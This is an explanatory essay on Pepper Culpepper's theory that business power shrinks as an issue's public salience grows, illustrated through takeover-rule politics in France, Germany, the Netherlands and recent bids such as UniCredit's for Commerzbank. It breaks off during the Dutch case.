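# Quiet politics and the limits that public attention sets on business power

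## What quiet politics means and why attention should matter

Quiet politics is policy-making on issues that most voters ignore. Organised interests, most often large firms and their associations, settle the rules with officials and legislators away from public view. In noisy politics, many voters follow the issue, so parties take positions on it and elected politicians compete over it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper used this contrast to explain how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan developed their rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires control of a company against the wishes of its managers.

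The takeover cases are part of a more general puzzle about when business gets its way in politics. Democratic governments often pass the laws business wants, although managers make up a tiny part of the electorate. Yet business also loses some fights badly after spending heavily on them. Wealth alone doesn't explain this well, since the firms that lose are often as rich as the firms that win. Culpepper answers in his closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

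Business power here means the ability of firms or their associations to obtain rules they prefer against opposition, so a government that adopts a rule everybody wanted has not yielded to business power. Culpepper focuses on the organisations that represent the managers of large firms, whose interests can conflict with those of other people with capital. In takeovers, for example, managers may want protection from bidders, while pension funds and other large shareholders want the freedom to sell to them.

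### Salience

Culpepper defines the political salience of an issue as its importance to the average voter relative to other political issues, in a passage of the book quoted in *Quiet politics*, a review on the blog Understanding Society. A voter may therefore hold a firm opinion on auditing rules but give them no weight when voting, because wages and hospitals matter more.

The importance voters give an issue can change quickly. In March 2014 the polling firm YouGov asked British adults for their top three concerns at the next general election, and only 13% mentioned Europe. After the Conservatives won in 2015 on a promise of a referendum, membership of the European Union became the defining issue of British politics. In *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (2021), Morgan and Ibsen use this and similar cases to argue that no policy area is quiet by nature, and that people make an issue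 salient by setting the agenda from above or mobilising from below. Culpepper agrees only in part. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) he counts immigration, trade, executive pay and income taxes as issues that voters in most places care about, though their salience rises and falls. This reservation matters to the theory because, if salience depended wholly on the course of each fight, nobody could predict which fights firms should find hard.

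### From inattention to influence

Voters have limited attention, so elections can discipline politicians on only a handful of issues. A modern economy runs on thousands of rules. On issues voters don't follow, a legislator who votes against majority opinion faces little electoral risk, because few people will notice or remember the vote.

Politicians respond to what they expect voters to do. In Culpepper's account, popular sovereignty works only when politicians think voters care about an issue and inform themselves about it. The following invented example uses some arithmetic to show the incentive.

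Suppose that a legislator leads her opponent by 2 percentage points of the electorate among voters who are indifferent to a certain rule. A further share of the electorate, *s* per cent, will vote on that rule alone, and these voters split 70 to 30 against the position that a firm wants. If she sides with the firm and her opponent does not, her overall margin in points is

$$M = 2 + 0.3s - 0.7s = 2 - 0.4s.$$

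Siding with the firm cuts her lead by 0.4*s*. With *s* at 1% she still wins by 1.6 points, at 5% her lead is gone, and at 10% she loses by 2 points. Opinion about the rule is 70 to 30 in all three cases, so she could learn almost nothing about her risk of losing from a poll that reported only that split.

More generally, with a lead of *L* points and a proportion *p* of the issue's voters against the firm, the danger begins when *s* exceeds *L*/(2*p* − 1). A legislator with a lead of 10 points can ignore the issue until a quarter of the electorate votes on it. If the split is only 55 to 45, the original lead of 2 points lasts until *s* reaches 20%. If most of the voters who care agree with the firm, attention helps the firm. The claim that high salience weakens business therefore also assumes that the voters who start paying attention to an issue want something different from what managers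 want. That is often true of executive pay, but it need not be true of every issue.

While *s* is small, the legislator can listen to whoever turns up, and those people mostly work for firms. Culpepper attributes managers' influence under these conditions to their superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and ranks both above campaign donations. Lobbying capacity depends largely on organisation. An association's permanent staff can follow a dull bill through every stage and know which official to ring. A reforming politician or an activist shareholder can rarely keep that up without public interest. The arrangement also suits governments. Morgan and Ibsen point out that ministers generally want a favourable environment for business and need firms to tell them what that would take.

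Deference to expertise is the readiness of legislators and journalists to accept what business says about technical matters. This is reasonable, because managers already know how a takeover defence works, while a politician would need weeks to learn it and would win no votes for doing so. But managers also have a stake in the outcome, and a legislator who has not studied the subject can't easily tell how much of what they say reflects expertise and how much reflects self-interest.

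The same deference shapes who sits on committees. In 1991 the London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council set up a British committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, a former chairman of Cadbury Schweppes, to work out best practice in running companies. Its 1992 code was voluntary, and listed companies could depart from it if they explained why. According to the *Quiet politics* review, Culpepper cites the Cadbury Committee as a case in which senior managers had great power to write the rules for their own conduct. They did not have to defeat a stricter law in parliament, because the terms of the discussion already favoured a code. Culpepper later described such committees as an institutional bias in favour of business that nobody is likely to challenge on a low-salience issue unless firms themselves disagree.

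Managers' presence on a committee shows only that they had the opportunity to exercise power. A committee without managers might write rules that no company could follow, and a rule that managers like may also be a good rule. To show that managers used their power, a researcher has to find someone who wanted a different rule and lost.

Managers have much influence over how the press covers obscure subjects, because journalists value businesspeople for their knowledge and quotations. Reporters can present a takeover rule as a defence of national firms against raiders, or as a device that keeps poor managers in their jobs. Readers can draw different conclusions depending on the framing, and when few reporters know the field, they tend to adopt the framing of whoever explains it to them.

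Business influence weakens once voters take notice. After the American energy company Enron collapsed, concern about accounting firms' conflicts of interest spread beyond specialists. According to the *Quiet politics* review, Culpepper reasons that such events make it worthwhile for business reporters to learn the technical details and for politicians to take up the issue. Firms keep their money and their lobbyists, but they become one of many groups trying to be heard. Expert advice may now seem self-interested, and a minister close to an election may not want voters to see the government doing business a favour.

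Whoever is losing in private therefore has a reason to go public. E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, built a theory of politics on this point in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He compared political conflict to a street fight that draws a crowd. The outcome depends on how far the bystanders join in, and they seldom join both sides equally. The side that is winning wants to keep the fight private, and the side that is losing wants to widen it. Culpepper draws heavily on this idea and adds an account of what firms do when the public isn't paying attention, along with a claim about which issues are likely to attract its attention. In his account, when weaker parties win, they do so by attracting media coverage to an issue. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones find a similar pattern across American policy in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. For long periods,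 policy follows standard procedures and attracts little public attention. At other times, new problems reach the agenda and policy changes dramatically.

Trade unions also use quiet methods. In Denmark, the leaders of powerful unions have long preferred to settle labour-market questions privately with employers. Morgan and Ibsen report that union members rejected several of these deals after the media and rivals within the labour movement showed who would lose from them. The losers defeated both their own leaders and the employers by widening the conflict, much as Schattschneider would have expected.

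### Instrumental and structural power

Lobbying, donating, advertising and supplying expertise are forms of instrumental power, the influence firms gain through political activity. Structural power comes from governments' dependence on private investment. Firms decide where and when to invest, and jobs and tax revenue depend on those decisions, so a government may drop a proposal for fear of losing investment before any lobbyist has asked it to. In practice the two mix, as when a business association lobbies against a tax by warning ministers that it will drive factories abroad.

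The distinction matters because quiet and noise may affect the two forms differently. Publicity can discredit a lobbyist, but it does not make a country less dependent on its car factories. In Hungary after 2010, for example, Viktor Orbán's government was loudly nationalist and put punishing taxes on foreign banks, yet it kept making deals with the German car makers on which the country's growth relied. Culpepper concludes from this case that structural power is granular, meaning that it belongs to particular firms that matter to a particular economy and varies with what is happening in noisy politics. He also treats the dependence as mutual, since a company with factories in a country needs the government that regulates them.

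Culpepper's 2011 book focuses mainly on the instrumental side of business power, which includes lobbying and deference. A critic may fairly ask whether it explains cases where firms hardly need to lobby.

### Two grids

Salience affects who takes part in a decision. Culpepper combines it with a second distinction, between formal and informal rules, which affects where the decision is made. Formal rules are laws and regulations. *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky, 2004) defines informal institutions as shared rules that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. For example, firms that hold each other's shares may have a custom of never selling them to a raider, which can stop a takeover as effectively as a law can.

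Combining salience, or how much voters care, with the formality of the rules gives four kinds of decision-making. When salience is low and the rules are formal, officials and the affected interests work out the law between them while most legislators pay little attention. When salience is low and the rules are informal, private organisations govern themselves, as with the Cadbury code. When salience is high and the rules are formal, parties fight over legislation, as they do over income tax. Informal rules can also be salient, chiefly where large membership organisations bargain while the public is paying attention, as Danish unions and employers did once their deals became news.

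Managers should be strongest on issues that draw little public attention and are settled informally. They can change a practice among themselves without a vote, and their opponents may have no bill to amend. A researcher who counted only laws won or lost would miss this part of business power.

This grid does not measure how hard an issue is to understand. In 1986, William Gormley, a scholar of regulation, had proposed a different grid that crosses salience with complexity, meaning how much specialist knowledge a person needs to judge a rule. He named each of the four resulting patterns after a place.

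| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low salience** | Street-level politics | Board room politics |
| **High salience** | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |

In board room politics, the subject is technical and the public is absent, so regulated firms and specialist officials deal with each other. Culpepper's takeover rules would mostly belong here. Street-level politics covers matters that are neither prominent nor difficult, and much depends on the discretion of junior officials such as inspectors. In hearing room politics, the public is interested and can follow the argument, so elected politicians and citizens' groups get involved. In operating room politics, people care a great deal about the outcome but still have to rely on specialists for the technical decisions. The licensing of a nuclear power station is a fair example, because thousands may march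 against it but few of them could check a calculation about the cooling system.

Gormley's grid distinguishes "technical" from "quiet", which are easy to confuse. The two do tend to go together. Morgan and Ibsen think noise is less likely the more technical an issue gets, but they add that technical issues can still become noisy, and be distorted in the process. In *The Interest Ecology of Finance*, Pagliari and Young measured how much dissent reached financial regulators in public consultations. They found that few voices from outside business took part, and that technical complexity affected the level of dissent, as did the institutional setting and the global financial crisis.

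"Operating room" issues, which are both highly salient and highly complex, are difficult for Culpepper's argument. Salience should weaken firms, but complexity should preserve the deference that makes them strong. Plausibly, the public forces a law to pass and specialists then settle the details that determine what it does. Whether business has lost in such a case depends on which of the two decisions one considers.

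### Rival explanations

Other theories also explain why firms win and lose, and on some issues they predict the same result as Culpepper's.

The most familiar of these explanations is party government. Parties of the left and right want different rules for business, voters choose between them, and the rules change with the government. Another explanation is coalitions of interests. Managers may ally with workers against shareholders, for example, and the stronger alliance gets the law it wants. Culpepper tested both explanations against his takeover cases and rejected them. In a passage quoted in the *Quiet politics* review, he reports that the rules favoured by the managers of large firms prevailed in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition.

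Torben Iversen and David Soskice take a more optimistic view of democracy in *Democracy and Prosperity*, arguing that business is politically weak in advanced capitalist countries and that decisive voters determine the course of economic policy. This idea comes from median voter theory, which holds that if two parties compete along a single line from left to right, each has to win over the voter in the middle, and money can't change where the middle is. Culpepper accepts that voters can discipline governments in this way, but objects that they can do it only on a small number of issues because they can't attend to them all.

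Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, by contrast, describe American politics as organised combat, a long contest between groups in which the rich have gained the upper hand by turning economic resources into political power. Hersh, reviewing research on business leaders in politics, identifies a substantial body of work that describes business elites as dominant in the contemporary United States. Institutions are part of the explanation. In *The American Political Economy*, Hacker, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues argue that the divided American system favours those who can work across many venues over long periods, and well-funded organisations can do this better than a public that is only briefly angry. This is a serious challenge to a theory based on attention, because a firm that loses while the public is watching can try again once attention fades.

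Cornelia Woll doubts that politics is best understood as combat between organised groups. In *Politics in the Interest of Capital* (2016), she compares how governments rescued their banks in the financial crisis and concludes that, given the structural power of finance, differences in lobbying cannot explain why the rescues varied between countries. She adds that organised groups matter less in American politics than scholars usually assume, and that an account centred on them applies poorly to Europe. If she is right, lobbying capacity may explain less than Culpepper thought.

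These theories predict different results when a majority of voters opposes what firms want. Iversen and Soskice would expect business to lose whether the issue is prominent or obscure, and Hacker and Pierson would expect it to win more often than not either way. The result should depend on who is in office under party government, and on how badly the country needs the firm's investment under a structural view. Only Culpepper expects the result to change with the level of attention even when the government, the firm and the economy stay the same.

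### What would count against the claim

The strongest evidence against Culpepper's argument would be a series of cases in which an issue ranked high in voters' concerns, most of the voters who cared opposed the firms' position, and united firms still got the rule they wanted. A single case would do little to weaken the argument, because Culpepper claims that business influence shrinks as attention grows, not that it vanishes. Regular defeats of united managers on issues that nobody was following would count against the argument just as much. The best test is probably to follow one issue in one country as attention rises and falls. If the rules stayed as friendly to business when attention was highest as when it was lowest, attention would not be limiting business influence.

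Such tests are hard to run. Researchers have to measure salience independently of the result, using polls or counts of press coverage from before the decision. Otherwise they will be tempted to call an issue noisy because business lost. They also need evidence from the time of what firms wanted. An association that expects defeat may ask for less and then appear to have got its way.

Selection is also a problem. Firms try to keep their most valuable arrangements out of the news, so the fights that become public may be unrepresentative, with too many scandals among them. A scandal draws attention and also turns opinion against the company, which in the invented example means raising both *s* and *p*. The firm's defeat may therefore owe as much to hostile opinion as to attention.

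Firms sometimes win political fights that draw public attention by persuading voters. A defender of the theory could reply that the voters who cared had come to agree with the firms, so no majority was ignored. That reply is fair if public opinion favored the firms from the start. But if the firms' own spending changed public opinion, attention gave them a new way to use their money, which counts against the simple claim that attention limits business power.

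## Takeover rules in France and Germany

A hostile bidder offers to buy a company's shares directly from their owners. If enough owners sell, the bidder can install a new board and dismiss the managers who resisted. Culpepper chose the rules on hostile bids as his main test of business power because the managers of a country's largest firms have the most at stake, while few voters know the rules.

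The American legal scholar Henry Manne made the classic argument for hostile takeovers in 1965. A badly run company, he wrote, has a low share price, which attracts outsiders who think they could run it better, so managers who want to keep their jobs must keep the share price up. Höpner and Jackson (2001), in *An Emerging Market for Corporate Control?*, reviewed the research and found only weak and mixed support for this. Some British and American studies did not find that targets had performed worse than other companies before the bid. The target's shareholders usually gain, because the bidder pays more than the market price, but the bidder's shareholders often lose.

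Part of that gain may come at the expense of workers. A new owner may abandon the understandings about jobs and pay that employees had with the old managers. Höpner (2003), in *European Corporate Governance Reform and the German Party Paradox*, adds that companies in countries with frequent hostile bids pay out more of the value they create to shareholders and less in wages. German workers have another reason for concern. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. They can use those seats to bargain over a factory closure, but they have no vote when shareholders decide whether to sell. Managers and workers therefore often want the same protection from bidders, which makes it hard to tell whose influence produced it.

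Patient capital, meaning shares held by long-term owners who will not sell to a hostile bidder, gives a company protection that needs no statute. If such owners hold a fraction *f* of the votes, a bidder who wants a majority must win just over

$$\frac{0.5}{1-f}$$

of the votes that remain. With friendly owners at 10%, the bidder needs about 56% of the other votes. At 30% the figure is 71%, and at 50% no price will do.

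Legal defences can have a similar effect. A company's statutes may cap the votes of any one shareholder, or give double votes to people who have held their shares for several years. A government that privatises a firm may keep a "golden share" with special voting rights. Once a bid arrives, managers can look for a friendly investor or use a poison pill, which typically lets shareholders other than the bidder buy new shares cheaply, making control more expensive. Under board neutrality, managers need shareholders' approval to take such steps.

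In *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany*, a chapter of his book on quiet politics, Culpepper (2012) notes that what politicians in the two countries said did not match what happened. The French prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, called in 2005 for "a veritable economic patriotism", but by then French companies had dismantled much of their protection against bidders. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had expressed openness to hostile takeovers in 1999, but they remained rare in Germany. Culpepper attributes this to the managers of large firms, who wanted different things in the two countries and got what they wanted in both.

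### How France opened

French managers dismantled takeover barriers that the state had helped to build. When governments privatised large companies from the mid-1980s, they coaxed banks and industrial firms into holding stakes in one another and sharing directors, which created groups of friendly shareholders known as *noyaux durs*, or hard cores. The formal rules were more open than France's reputation suggests. Clift (2008) points out in *The Political Economy of the Market for Corporate control in France* that France had had a board neutrality rule since 1989 and in many respects followed British practice. Most of the protection therefore came from an informal institution, the custom of holding on to each other's shares.

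During the 1990s many large French firms began to grow by buying other companies, at home and abroad. This made hard cores less useful to them, because money tied up in other companies' shares couldn't pay for acquisitions, and companies with hard cores were difficult to buy. In 1996 the insurer AXA took over its rival UAP, which was at the centre of one of the networks, and then sold many of the stakes it had acquired. Other firms also sold their stakes, and none of these sales required a vote in Parliament.

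Clift cites a 2003 count of the hard cores that remained in the CAC 40, the index of leading French companies. The hard core held less than 30% of the capital in half of these companies, less than 20% in fifteen, and less than 10% in five. These firms had become much easier to buy, but French companies were still better protected from takeover than British ones. Clift also reports that eight of the twenty largest French companies still had a controlling shareholder, and that some firms kept voting ceilings or double votes.

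This episode fits Culpepper's expectation that managers are strongest where rules are informal and few people are watching. It is weaker evidence that managers overcame opposition, because hardly anyone with power seems to have fought to keep the cores in the 1990s. Villepin, as head of government, did appeal to firms to behave differently, but by then most of the selling was over.

The employers' organisations provide a better test because they took sides in a legislative dispute. According to Culpepper, market-minded managers took control of them at about the same time as firms were selling their stakes. Ernest-Antoine Seillière became president of the main federation, the CNPF, in December 1997, and the federation renamed itself MEDEF the following year. His predecessor had resigned over the government's plan for a 35-hour week, so the change of leadership resulted partly from a very public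 dispute about working time. Between 2001 and 2006, as the European Union debated a common takeover law and France then implemented it, the employers' organisations pressed for rules that kept French companies open to bids.

French employers did not get everything they wanted. In 2005 rumours that the American company PepsiCo might bid for the food group Danone set off a political outcry, and in early 2006 Mittal Steel made a hostile bid for the steelmaker Arcelor. The French law of March 2006 kept board neutrality but let companies drop it when the bidder was not subject to the same rule. It also let shareholders approve a kind of poison pill in the form of warrants, which are rights to buy new shares cheaply. Clift considers this a departure from France's earlier liberal rules. The law moved away from the employers' declared position while takeovers were in the headlines, as Culpepper would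 expect. But some managers who feared a bid may have welcomed the change.

Clift finds that, outside a few sectors such as defence and banking, the French state lacked the powers to act on its hostility to foreign bidders. Ministers' strong words may have put off a half-hearted bidder for Danone, but Mittal still bought Arcelor.

### How Germany kept its defences

The German case begins with two corporate scandals. The industrial group Metallgesellschaft nearly collapsed in the 1990s under debts it had not disclosed, although three of the country's biggest banks were substantial shareholders. When Daimler-Benz adopted American accounting rules to list its shares in New York, it reported losses of more than a billion dollars, where German rules had shown a healthy profit. Cioffi (2002), in *Restructuring “Germany Inc.”*, explains that the supervisory boards of such companies might know very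 little. Managers commonly gave board members the auditor's report only at the meeting where it was to be approved, and collected the copies at the end.

In 1998 Helmut Kohl's coalition government, led by the Christian Democrats (CDU), passed a company law reform known as KonTraG. It strengthened supervisory boards and shareholders' rights, abolished voting caps in listed companies, and limited how firms could vote the shares they held in each other. Popular anger at the banks helped politicians campaign on the issue, but Cioffi concludes that it did not determine the content of the law, which ministry experts, business associations and moderates in the two main parties worked out among themselves. Large financial institutions blocked any forced sale of their shareholdings, and unions blocked any weakening of workers' representation on the supervisory board.

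That sounds like quiet politics, apart from the unions' success, but the law took away defences that managers might later need. If managers usually get their way on obscure legislation, it is puzzling that they allowed this. Perhaps few of them expected to need the defences, since Germany had seen only a handful of hostile bids. The big banks also wanted a modern stock market, which the reform would help to create.

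In November 1999 the British mobile-phone company Vodafone made a hostile bid for Mannesmann, a 109-year-old industrial group from Düsseldorf that had moved into telecommunications. Vodafone was 15 years old and had fewer than half as many employees, but it could pay with its own shares, which investors valued highly. Mannesmann had no large block of patient shareholders to protect it. Its managers fought the bid until February 2000, when they gave in. Höpner and Jackson put the value of the deal at almost DM 390 billion, which made it one of the largest takeovers in the world.

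Soon afterwards the German parliament passed a tax reform that let companies sell their stakes in other companies without paying tax on the gain. Much of the remaining patient capital could now disappear. Managers of other large firms had seen what might happen to them and wanted a law that would let them resist takeovers.

The European Commission's draft directive on takeovers, first presented in 1989, would have made board neutrality the rule across the Union. Under Article 9, once a hostile bid had been made, managers could look for a friendlier buyer but needed shareholders' approval for any other defence. Critics wanted boards to be able to rely on a general authorisation that shareholders had granted up to 18 months earlier. Schröder's government, led by the Social Democrats (SPD), at first supported the draft. Volkswagen and other large companies lobbied against it, and in the spring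 of 2001 the government changed sides. On 4 July the European Parliament split 273 to 273, and the tie defeated the proposal. Höpner reports that 99% of the German members voted against it.

A German takeover act followed and took effect at the start of 2002. It lets managers defend the company against a bid with the supervisory board's consent and without a shareholder vote. Workers' representatives hold up to half the seats on that board, so the act gave them a large say in the decision, and they had their own reasons to fear a bidder.

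In Germany, government policy clearly differed from managers' preferences and then moved toward them. The same chancellor and coalition first backed board neutrality and then led the opposition to it, so a change of party can't explain the shift. But managers had unions on their side, and defeating the European Commission and investors who wanted an open market is weaker evidence of business power than defeating organised labour would have been.

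The Union finally adopted a directive in 2004 by making the disputed parts optional. A member state may decline to impose board neutrality or the "breakthrough" rule, which suspends voting caps and similar devices so that a bidder who has bought most of the capital can take control. Companies in that state may still adopt either rule, and a state may let companies that follow the rules suspend them when the bidder does not follow them. Germany imposed neither rule. Managers there have little reason to ask their shareholders to adopt board neutrality, so the compromise left the defences of 2002 largely intact.

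### Parties, owners and rival states

Höpner offers a different account, in which parties matter but take unexpected sides. During the 1990s the SPD favoured more disclosure, more accountable managers and weaker banks, while the CDU defended the old network of companies and banks. His first explanation is that workers and small shareholders have a common opponent in unaccountable managers, and that stronger shareholder rights also strengthen the works councils that represent employees inside firms. His second is that the SPD, which liked organised capitalism in the 1920s, changed its ideas after the Second World War.

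Callaghan (2009), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and the Politics of Corporate Governance*, notes that later work by Cioffi and Höpner found that left-leaning parties in Italy, France and the United States also promoted shareholder-friendly reforms against resistance from the right. In Germany, this partisan account helps to explain the pressure for reform in the 1990s better than managers' power does. It explains less well why the SPD voted with the CDU in 2001 to let managers resist bidders.

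Callaghan traces party positions to ownership instead. Where thousands of small investors own companies, more voters who are well off want an active takeover market, and workers face more bids that threaten their jobs. Where banks and large holders dominate, left-wing parties can attack these owners by supporting small shareholders, with little risk to their own voters. In Germany, share ownership spread while companies became easier to buy. On this reading, the SPD realised late that shareholder capitalism could hurt its supporters, and reversed its position on the directive.

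Her account explains the German reversal well, but it was not designed to explain why France and Germany ended up with different rules. In every year with data, more than half of the listed companies in each country had a single majority shareholder, compared with well under a tenth in Britain. Both countries also had left-wing governments from 1998 to 2002. Under the two explanations, France and Germany should therefore have developed in roughly similar ways. Their large firms did pursue different strategies, as Culpepper's argument requires. Ownership also depends partly on managers' decisions, since French companies became easier to buy when managers sold the hard cores. But workers also had a stronger position on German boards than on French ones, so a comparison of two countries can't rule out an alliance of managers and employees as the cause.

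Germany may also have been bargaining with its neighbours. Gordon (2003), in *An International Relations Perspective on the Convergence of Corporate Governance*, argues that Germany retreated from board neutrality because other European states were shielding their national champions. He compares this to a country raising its tariffs to negotiate lower ones all round. If Germany had only wanted equal treatment, it could have implemented the 2004 directive as France did, by imposing board neutrality with an exception for bidders who did not observe it. Its decision not to impose board neutrality at all looks more like what managers wanted. Gordon could answer that the final compromise left double voting rights and other foreign defences in place, so a German government still had grounds for complaint.

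### Mannesmann on the front page

German newspapers covered the battle for Mannesmann heavily for weeks, and Schröder publicly criticised Vodafone's bid, so the politics that followed may not have been quiet. Callaghan observes that takeover rules are rarely voters' main concern, but that contested bids put the subject on front pages and start heated political debates.

Heavy coverage doesn't prove that the issue was salient, however, since people can follow a takeover battle closely and still base their vote on unemployment. The battle ended seventeen months before the vote in the European Parliament. By then the question was when shareholders must authorise a takeover defence, which probably drew much less public attention than Mannesmann had.

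A critic could say that this rescues the theory too easily. If the public was still paying attention in 2001, German managers got the law they wanted under public scrutiny. The theory could also explain that, since a foreign bid for an old German employer may have put voters on the managers' side. To settle this, a researcher would have to measure attention to the rules themselves in the spring of 2001, separately from attention to Mannesmann. The battle for Mannesmann is weak evidence about voters' influence over business, because its managers lost to another company and to their own shareholders, while the government did not intervene.

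### The Florange law

France later passed a takeover law after a highly public dispute over the steelworks at Florange in Lorraine. The works belonged to ArcelorMittal, the company that Mittal had formed by buying Arcelor. In February 2012 François Hollande, then a presidential candidate, climbed onto a union van outside the works and promised a law to stop firms from closing plants that someone else would buy. That autumn ArcelorMittal announced that it would permanently close the last two blast furnaces, and a minister threatened to nationalise the site.

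The law of March 2014 required companies with at least 1,000 employees to look for a buyer before closing a site, which MEDEF opposed. Parliament had also voted to fine firms that refused a serious offer, but the Constitutional Council struck down the fine as too great a restriction on property and the freedom of enterprise. After that ruling, the part of the law closest to Hollande's promise mainly required firms to search for a buyer and to consult.

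Other clauses changed takeover law. One ended board neutrality as France's default by letting boards defend against a bid without shareholder approval, unless the company's statutes said otherwise. Another gave double votes to shareholders in listed companies once they had held registered shares for two years, unless a two-thirds majority of shareholders' votes rejected the change. Both clauses make takeovers harder, and one might suspect that managers had slipped them into a popular bill.

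After the law passed, Renault's managers proposed to keep one vote per share. In April 2015 the French state, already a large shareholder, raised its stake from 15% to almost 20% to defeat the proposal, and it succeeded. The government had its own reason to favor double votes, since they let it keep its influence over companies while owning fewer shares. Public attention had allowed politicians to pass a law that business did not want, which supports Culpepper's argument. But the law's technical clauses let each company choose its own rules, and many kept the old ones.

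### UniCredit and Commerzbank

The Italian bank UniCredit has since tested how much protection the German rules give. The Irish Times' *Italian wile trumps German ineptitude to secure Commerzbank deal* (2026) recounts how UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, discreetly built up a stake in Commerzbank and then bought shares that the German state was selling. The state had owned part of Commerzbank since rescuing it in the financial crisis.

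UniCredit announced an unsolicited offer for Commerzbank on 16 March 2026. According to the chronology by Sims and O'Donnell (2026), Commerzbank's managers, the German government and an important union all expressed reservations that day. Commerzbank formally rejected the offer on 18 May, and the government did so on 16 June. Managers, workers and ministers were therefore on the same side of a dispute that the press followed closely.

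They lost, and UniCredit (2026) reported on 8 July that it would have 47.59% of the shares. It already owned 26.77% and had the right to another 3.22%, a total of 29.99%. In Germany, anyone who reaches 30% must offer to buy out all the other shareholders, but a bidder who crosses that line through a voluntary offer has met the obligation. UniCredit could therefore make a low offer. The owners of only about a quarter of the remaining shares accepted, which was enough to give it effective control.

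Publicity won Commerzbank's managers the government's support, although attention is usually expected to turn politicians against business. But the government owned only about 13% of the bank and could not stop other shareholders from selling. The German takeover act lets a board resist a bid, but that helps little when the company has no large group of patient owners. UniCredit, the bidder, is also a very large business, so the outcome is a poor measure of whether voters can restrain business in general. The outcome does suggest that in Germany, as earlier in France, informal ties between owners protected managers more than the law did.

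The government dropped its opposition on 19 November. Daily Sabah's *Germany, UniCredit reach agreement on Commerzbank takeover* reports that UniCredit promised to keep Commerzbank listed and based in Frankfurt and to expand its lending to small and medium-sized companies. UniCredit did not rule out compulsory redundancies, and Orcel plans to cut about 7,000 jobs at Commerzbank, which has around 40,000 staff. The Irish Times describes the lending commitment as aspirational rather than legal.

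UniCredit received its last regulatory approval a week later, from Poland, where Commerzbank owns most of another bank. UniCredit then asked to replace nine of the ten shareholder representatives on Commerzbank's supervisory board and to make Orcel its chairman, according to Hindustan Times' *UniCredit seeks Commerzbank shake-up, proposes CEO Andrea Orcel as chairman*. On 3 December, it also requested a separate no-confidence vote on each of Commerzbank's seven top managers, though it had not decided whether to support every motion, according to Commerzbank's *UniCredit requests separate votes at the extraordinary general meeting* (2026). Shareholders will meet on 4 February 2027. Once the offer is complete, UniCredit will have 47.64% of the voting rights, which gives it a majority unless holders of more than about 95% of the votes take part.

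## Takeover rules in the Netherlands and Japan

Dutch managers wanted protection from hostile bids as much as German managers did, and company law and their companies' statutes gave them more of it. One governing party spent twelve years trying to remove that protection. Japanese managers lost the friendly owners who had protected them and had to find new defences while a takeover battle was national news.

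### The Dutch defences

Since 1971 large Dutch companies have come under a special "structure regime". It applied to companies with a works council, more than 100 employees and over 25 million guilders (about $12.5 million) of equity, according to De Jong, DeJong and colleagues in *The Role of Self-Regulation in Corporate Governance* (2000). In these companies the supervisory board took over shareholders' usual powers to adopt the annual accounts, appoint the managers and choose new supervisory board members. Shareholders and the works council could only propose candidates for the board or object to them, according to Eurofound's *Corporate governance* (1998). A bidder could therefore buy most of the shares and still be unable to replace the managers or the supervisory board.

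Companies added further defences through their share structures. De Jong and colleagues studied 132 non-financial companies on the Amsterdam exchange and counted each defence once for every year a company had it. By this count, the structure regime covered 69.7% of cases.

| Defence | How it works | Share of company-years, 1992–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Protective preference shares | A friendly foundation buys new voting shares cheaply when a bid arrives | 64.7% |
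| Priority shares | Their holders have special rights, for example over mergers or board nominations | 40.9% |
| Certificates | A trust office keeps the shares and their votes, and investors get certificates that pay the dividends | 38.4% |
| Voting limits | No shareholder may cast more than a set share of the votes, normally 1% | 16.5% |

Preference shares were remarkably cheap. The foundation paid only their face value, and just a quarter of that up front. Suppose that a company has 100 million ordinary shares with a face value of 1 guilder and a market price of 40 guilders. When a bid arrives, it issues 100 million preference shares to the foundation, which pays 25 million guilders and gets as many votes as all the ordinary shareholders together. A bidder who has spent 4 billion guilders on every ordinary share then has exactly half the votes, which is not a majority. If the company issues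 *q* preference shares for each ordinary share, a bidder with a fraction *x* of the ordinary shares has

$$\frac{x}{1+q}$$

of the votes. Some companies could issue only one preference share for every two ordinary ones. Their bidders needed just over 75% of the ordinary shares.

### Forty recommendations

The Amsterdam exchange had pressed companies to give up these defences since the mid-1980s. *Revisiting the Party Paradox of Finance Capitalism* (Schnyder 2008) reports that the listed companies founded an association, the VEUO, in 1988 to resist the pressure. In 1996 the two sides agreed to set up a committee on corporate governance under Jaap Peters, the retired head of the insurer Aegon. Its members came from business, the exchange, universities and bodies that represented shareholders and pension funds, but not from unions. Like the Cadbury Committee in Britain, it wrote a voluntary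 code.

Commissie Peters' *Corporate Governance in Nederland* (1997) contained forty recommendations, many of them about how supervisory boards should work and report. The committee took the existing rules on takeover defences as its starting point and proposed no change in the law except to the tax treatment of share buybacks. The quotations at the front of the report include a remark by Diderot, who thought Dutch trading rules were excellent because the merchants had written them.

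The members acknowledged the shareholders' complaint, writing that Dutch defences often worked against investors in ordinary times as well as during a bid. They wanted trust offices to let certificate holders vote in normal circumstances, but they made this a suggestion, which ranked below a recommendation, and left companies to discuss it with their shareholders in 1998. When critics objected that nobody could enforce the code, the members replied that they would assume good faith until someone proved otherwise.

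IR Impact's *A prayer without an end* (2000) reported that most companies had disregarded the bulk of the recommendations, "modest though these were". De Jong and colleagues compared 1997 with the five years before it and found no change in companies' governance or in its effect on their market value. A year is a short time to rewrite a company's statutes, but share prices suggested that investors didn't expect much to happen later either.

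Scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation. In a passage quoted in *Quiet politics*, Culpepper counts it as a success for the managers who dominated it, because they kept their defences, which was their highest political priority. A voluntary code also gave politicians a reason to wait. In late 1997 the Ministry of Finance sent Parliament a modest bill that would have let a court lift a company's defences for a buyer who had held 70% of the shares for at least a year, but it never became law.

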